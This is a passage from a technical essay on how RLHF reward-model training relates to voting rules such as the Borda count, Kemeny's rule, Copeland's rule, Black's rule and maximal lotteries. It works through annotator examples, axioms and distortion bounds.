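Changing the comparisons can restore unanimity. Each comparison has a vector of feature differences between its two outputs. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these vectors are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between outputs nobody has compared. The result requires at least two annotators with different tastes. The guarantee can fail if the lengths vary, even when the directions are evenly spread.

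The developer can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before calculating the loss. Distributing their directions uniformly is much harder, because real outputs vary far more in some features than in others. The developer might have to reweight the data or collect comparisons of unusual pairs.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead change the fitting method by adding an individual correction to each output's linear score. A linear program finds the smallest corrections that make the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, since majorities may form cycles that no scores can fully respect. Developers cannot calculate a correction for a new output, so a second version of the program also penalises mistakes in the linear part, which they can reuse.

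They tested the linear part on 500 questions from the Habermas Machine data.

| Preferences the linear reward reversed | Usual loss | Second linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majorities | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All of these | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The total fell by 16.12 percentage points, or about nine-tenths. But the test covered the same statements that the researchers used to fit the rewards, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The 2.24% figure suggests that the usual loss seldom reverses a unanimous preference in practice, at least for a linear reward with 768 features. A full-size reward model also learns its own features and could do better or worse.

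This method's program follows majority preferences wherever they contain no cycles, so it would rank A first in the five-annotator example. The method therefore does not bring training closer to the Borda count. A developer who wants to keep Young's axioms would have to enforce only the unanimous preferences and find another way to settle the other comparisons.

### From scores to the final model

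Even a reward model that follows the Borda count exactly does not necessarily make the Borda winner the most common output, because the final model keeps some of the original model's bias towards certain outputs. In the idealised later training that Halpern and colleagues describe, the original model's odds of writing an output are multiplied by a factor that grows with the output's score. In the five-annotator example, B's score is about 0.30 higher than A's. If the original model wrote A twice as often as B and β, the strength of the later training, is 1, the trained model still writes A about one and a half times as often as B. B becomes the more common output only when β exceeds about 2.3.

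Limited data also make exact ties rare. If annotators are evenly divided on a pair and the developer collects 100 independent answers, the sample splits exactly 50–50 only about 8% of the time. So in practice, cancellation can only require the scores to be close.

The table omits these last two effects and covers training with a penalty just large enough to keep the scores finite. An asterisk marks an entry that follows from the examples and calculations here rather than from a published theorem.

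| Condition | Ideal training | Groups see different pairs | Annotators only pick a favourite | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Holds | Can fail* | Holds* | Can fail* |
| Consistency | Holds | Can fail* | Holds* | Can fail* |
| Faithfulness | Holds | Holds if the lone annotator compares every pair* | Holds* | Can fail* |
| Cancellation | Holds | Can fail* | Can fail* | Holds* |
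| Unanimity | Holds | Can fail* | Can end in a tie* | Can fail (Ge and colleagues) |

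## Other rules and what they give up

In the five-annotator example, three annotators rank A first, which makes A the Condorcet winner. A therefore wins under Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule, Black's rule and maximal lotteries. Each of these rules drops or weakens Young's consistency axiom.

### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, gives ABC here. Young and Levenglick prove that it is the only neutral ranking rule that satisfies both a consistency axiom for whole rankings and a Condorcet axiom.

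Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, points out that people often misstate the theorem, because its Condorcet axiom is stronger than the usual one. The axiom applies throughout a winning ranking, not just to the top output. For any two adjacent outputs, at least half the annotators must prefer the higher one. If exactly half do, the ranking with those two swapped must also win.

Young and Levenglick's theorem is compatible with their other result, that no rule for choosing winners satisfies both consistency and Condorcet consistency. When a rule chooses rankings instead, consistency applies only if two groups share a best ranking, which happens less often than sharing a winner. The example with nine annotators, which showed the conflict between the two axioms, also shows how Kemeny's rule avoids it.

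| Group | Best rankings under Kemeny's rule | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| First six: 2 ABC, 2 BCA, 2 CAB | ABC, BCA and CAB | A, B and C |
| Other three: 2 BAC, 1 ABC | BAC | B |
| All nine | ABC | A |

B wins in both groups, so Young's consistency axiom requires B to win overall. Consistency for rankings doesn't apply here because no ranking is best in both groups, so Kemeny's rule can select A without violating it.

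This defence is more convincing if the developer wants a full ranking, because the two groups do disagree about that. If the developer wants only the best output, it seems odd that the order of the others should matter. The problem arises only with a fairly large panel. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, report that with three outputs, nine annotators is the smallest number at which the two axioms for winners conflict.

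Lederer notes that scoring rules, including the Borda count, also satisfy consistency for rankings. So the Condorcet axiom singles out Kemeny's rule, just as cancellation singles out the Borda count among Young's scoring rules. Two annotators are enough to show how Kemeny's rule and the Borda count differ. If one ranks ABC and the other BCA, A ties with each of its rivals, and both annotators put B above C. Under Kemeny's rule, the three rankings with B above C (ABC, BAC and BCA) are equally good, so A and B both win. Under the Borda count, B wins alone with three points to A's two.

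Kemeny's rule is hard to compute when there are many options. This doesn't matter for a single prompt with a few outputs, since a computer has only 24 rankings to check for four outputs and 362,880 for nine. But a reward model has to score an unlimited number of outputs, so it would need some other method.

### Copeland's rule and majority labels

Some developers may already use Copeland's rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before training, and discard the minority's answers as noise. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show what this does to the reward model. The procedure has three steps:

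1. Count how many annotators prefer each output in a pair.
2. Replace all their answers with a single label for the majority's choice.
3. Train the reward model on these labels with the usual loss.

As with the Borda count, training matches each output's total wins, but every share P(x,y) is now 0 or 1, so the total is the number of head-to-head majorities the output wins. In the five-annotator example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the reward model ranks them ABC.

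When there is a Condorcet winner, no label goes against it, so training again needs a small penalty to keep the scores finite. The correspondence with Copeland's rule relies on every pair having a majority. Suppose four annotators rank ABC, ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B and B beats C, each by three to one, but A and C tie, so the modified loss ignores that pair. A and B each win one majority, yet A gets the higher score because it never loses. Recording a tie as half a win for each output restores the correspondence.

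Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous one. B's five-to-nothing lead over C, which makes B the Borda winner, counts no more than A's three-to-two lead over B. That is a strange way to treat the data if the developer believes the size of a majority is evidence about the outputs.

Xiao and colleagues have a separate result for data in which every pair gets a label from exactly one annotator. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. Ordinary training on such data satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. They suggest that this helps explain why reward models work well in practice.

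However, the majority on each pair is only three annotators to two. Suppose the developer picks one of the five annotators at random for each of the three pairs.

| Labels | Chance | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 36% | A |
| A beats B but loses to C | 24% | All three tie |
| A loses to B | 40% | B |

Training always finds the Condorcet winner among the labels, if there is one, but this is B slightly more often than A. So the theorem does not show that training agrees with the majority of the annotators. On average, A wins 1.2 comparisons, B 1.4 and C 0.4, which are the Borda scores divided by five. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts, each judged by different people, would probably average over these draws and end up closer to the Borda count.

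Unanimity can also fail with this kind of data. If the labels put A over B, B over C and C over A, all three outputs get the same score, although every available comparison of A with B favours A.

### Black's rule

Black's rule, which Duncan Black proposed in 1958, chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses the Borda count otherwise. In the five-annotator example, A is the Condorcet winner, so the rule chooses A without using the Borda scores.

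Young and Levenglick called Black's rule "somewhat ad hoc" because Black had not derived it from axioms. In *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, Barberà and Bossert (2025) provide what they believe is the first such derivation. They begin with two axioms that single out the Borda count.

The first axiom applies to two outputs when all the annotators who place something between them rank the two in the same order. Each annotator gives one point to whichever of the two they prefer, plus one for every output in between, and the output with more points must rank higher. A and B meet this condition in the five-annotator example. Three annotators put A directly above B, which gives A three points. The other two rank B above C and C above A, which gives B four points, so the axiom requires B to rank above A.

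The second axiom reduces other cases to this kind. If one annotator ranks A over B, a second ranks B over A, and each places another output between the two, then moving A one place closer to B in both rankings must not change the collective order of A and B.

This derivation has the advantage over Young's that it works for a fixed panel, without imaginary groups of annotators. But it is less likely to persuade A's supporters, because this derivation's first axiom states the answer they object to, while Young's axioms lead to B through several reasonable-looking steps.

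For Black's rule, Barberà and Bossert require any Condorcet winner to come first and apply both axioms only when there is none. They add one more axiom for profiles with no Condorcet winner. If the developer adds outputs that everyone ranks above all the existing ones, and there is still no Condorcet winner, the existing outputs must keep their order. They need this axiom because the steps of their proof could otherwise create a Condorcet winner.

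The result gives Black's rule an axiomatic basis, but I don't think it answers the objection that the rule is ad hoc, because the axioms switch from one principle to the other at the same point the rule does.

The switch can also be abrupt. If a million annotators rank ABC and another million rank BCA, A ties with both rivals, so there is no Condorcet winner and B wins by a million points. If one more annotator ranks ABC, A becomes the Condorcet winner and wins. Copeland's rule changes its winner in the same way, so both rules violate the continuity axiom that Smith and Young used. Under Kemeny's rule, A and B are already tied, and the extra annotator only breaks the tie.

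### Maximal lotteries

A lottery gives each output a probability of being chosen. It is maximal if, on average, it does at least as well as any single output in head-to-head comparisons. If m(x,y) is the margin of x over y, the probabilities p(x) must satisfy

Σ p(x)·m(x,y) ≥ 0 for every output y,

where the sum is over all outputs x. John von Neumann's work on two-player games implies that such a lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so A wins the five-annotator example. If equal numbers of annotators rank ABC, BCA and CAB, each output gets a probability of one third.

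Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. The developer trains the language model so that people prefer its outputs to the strongest rival model's as often as possible, rather than reducing the comparisons to one score per output. Halpern and colleagues explain that for a single prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers include such a penalty and train the model against versions of itself to approach the target.

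In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) recommend this method for language models. They illustrate it with five people who rank three colours in the same pattern as the five-annotator example.

The main theorem about maximal lotteries comes from Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. It uses two axioms:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups both choose a lottery, that lottery must be among those the combined group chooses.
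- Composition-consistency: adding variants of an output must not change the probability of any other output, and the variants must share the original's probability in the proportions they would get if they were the only options.

Variants here are clones, like B and C in the five-annotator example. A rule that follows the majority when there are only two outputs chooses A over B, and composition-consistency then requires A to still win when C is added.

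Under a few technical conditions, Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule without lotteries satisfies both axioms, and that maximal lotteries are the only rule with lotteries that does. The original theorem uses only the share of people with each ranking, and Brandl and Brandt extend it to finite numbers of voters. They also show that the theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible options, an assumption that suits language models better than elections.

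Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict between consistency and choosing Condorcet winners in much the same way as Kemeny's rule. In the example with nine annotators, the rule gives each output a probability of one third when applied to the first six, and chooses B with certainty when applied to the other three. No lottery is chosen for both groups, so population-consistency doesn't restrict the result for all nine.

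The escape is possible partly because population-consistency is weaker than Young's consistency. It lets the combined group choose lotteries besides those the two groups have in common. Suppose one group has the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and another has the same three reversed. In each group, the only maximal lottery gives A, B and C equal chances. When the groups combine, every pair is tied, so every lottery is maximal, whereas Young's consistency would allow only equal chances.

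Brandl and colleagues call their theorem "one possible resolution" of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. It shows that a developer who allows random choice can keep a reasonable form of consistency without accepting the Borda count. But someone who insists on Young's exact version of consistency cannot use maximal lotteries.

Random choice is less of a problem for a language model than for an election, because the model usually samples its outputs already. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are better suited to frequent, low-stakes decisions than to choosing a president. A developer might similarly accept lotteries for poems but not for medical advice.

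Maximal lotteries, however, do not give minorities a proportional share of the probability. If 51% of annotators rank A first, A is chosen with certainty. A random dictatorship picks an annotator at random and chooses that person's favourite, so in the five-annotator example A would have a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. It satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency, and it ignores everything below first place.

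### When there is no Condorcet winner

The rival rules agree on the five-annotator example, so it gives no reason to choose between them. They differ more when majorities form a cycle. In a profile from Lederer, three annotators rank ABCD, two rank BCDA and two rank CDAB. A beats B and B beats C, each by five to two, but C beats A by four to three. D is in effect a worse copy of C, because all seven annotators rank it immediately below C.

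| Rule | Winner without D | Winner with D |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A | C |
| Plurality | A | A |
| Kemeny's rule | A | A |
| Copeland's rule | A, B and C | B and C |
| Black's rule | A | C |
| Maximal lottery | A 3/7, B 1/7, C 3/7 | A 3/7, B 1/7, C 3/7 |

Without D, the Borda scores are 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. With D, they are 11, 12 and 13, so adding a copy that nobody prefers to the original reverses the order. Black's rule has the same weakness, because it uses the Borda count whenever there is a cycle.

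Adding one copy of C doesn't change the winner under Kemeny's rule, but adding three does. Ranking A first goes against the one-vote majorities that C and each of its copies have over A, while ranking A last goes against only A's three-vote majority over B. With C and three copies, the majorities against A have a total margin of four, so Kemeny's rule ranks B first and A last.

Under the maximal lottery, adding any number of such copies doesn't change the other outputs' probabilities, though near-copies can if some annotators don't rank them next to each other. The probabilities may look odd because, in a cycle of three, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets only 1/7 because C's lead over A is narrow.

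### How much average utility each rule can lose

Axioms do not measure how much annotators gain or lose from the result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any output could provide to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the highest possible average.

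They assume that every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that an annotator prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The number η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. An annotator picks an output worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73% of the time when η is 1, and 99.3% of the time when η is 5.

Noise helps here because it gives some information about how strong the preferences are. If annotators never made errors, either choice in the five-annotator example could be arbitrarily bad, because the rankings would be the same whether A's three supporters barely preferred it to B or B's two supporters barely preferred it to A.

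Gölz and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, the distortion of maximal lotteries is exactly

D = (η/2)·(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For the Borda count, and so for ordinary reward-model training in the ideal case, the distortion is at most D². When η is large, it is at least about η.

| η | Maximal lotteries | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
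| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Let U(x) be the average utility of x, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the share of annotators who prefer x to y satisfies

P(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ η·(U(x)/4 − ℓ·U(y)).

A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with every output, including the one with the highest average utility. The lottery's average utility, divided by 4, must therefore be at least ℓ times the highest, so the highest is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D times the lottery's. The Borda winner is only certain to win half its comparisons with the pool as a whole, so the proof for the Borda count has to use the inequality twice, which gives a bound of D².

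No method can guarantee a distortion below D for every number of outputs if each annotator makes only one comparison. Suppose η is 5, and 20% of annotators give A a utility of 1 and every other output 0. The other 80% give A 0 and every other output 0.1. A wins about half its comparisons with each rival, and the rivals split evenly with one another. The data therefore hardly distinguish A from the rest, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. If annotators make several comparisons each, a method that links each annotator's answers might do better.

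These are worst cases, and the Borda count can do better on a particular profile. Suppose η is 20 and annotators have these utilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.36** | **0.70** | **0.20** |

A wins 53% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so the maximal lottery chooses A. The Borda count chooses B, which has almost twice A's average utility. The bounds are a reason to prefer maximal lotteries if the developer wants to limit the worst outcome, but they do not show which method does better on typical prompts.

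The gap between the two methods can widen when training has to keep the language model close to the original. Maximal lotteries keep the same bound relative to the best model that stays equally close, but the distortion of ordinary reward-model training can grow exponentially with η. This happens, for example, when most comparisons involve an output C that the original model almost never writes. The scores of outputs A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C, even though the trained model effectively has to choose between A and B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the comparison pool matches what the original model writes.

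All these bounds assume that annotators' utilities are comparable, which someone who thinks rating scales are arbitrary will reject. The ratio also depends on where zero is. In the example with η equal to 5, halving every utility, then adding 0.5 and doubling η, would leave annotators' choices unchanged. But the averages would be 0.6 and 0.54, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.1.

### The rules compared

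All the rules in the table satisfy neutrality and faithfulness. Under continuity, a tiny group can only break ties. For the two rules that use lotteries, the weaker form of continuity also lets the group shift the probabilities slightly.

| Rule | Consistency for winners | Cancellation | Condorcet consistency | Unaffected by clones | Continuity | Five-annotator example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
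| Borda count | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | B |
| Plurality | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | A |
| Kemeny's rule | Only for rankings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A |
| Copeland's rule | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | A |
| Black's rule | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | A |
| Maximal lotteries | Weaker form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaker form | A |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | No | No | Yes | Weaker form | A 60%, B 40% |
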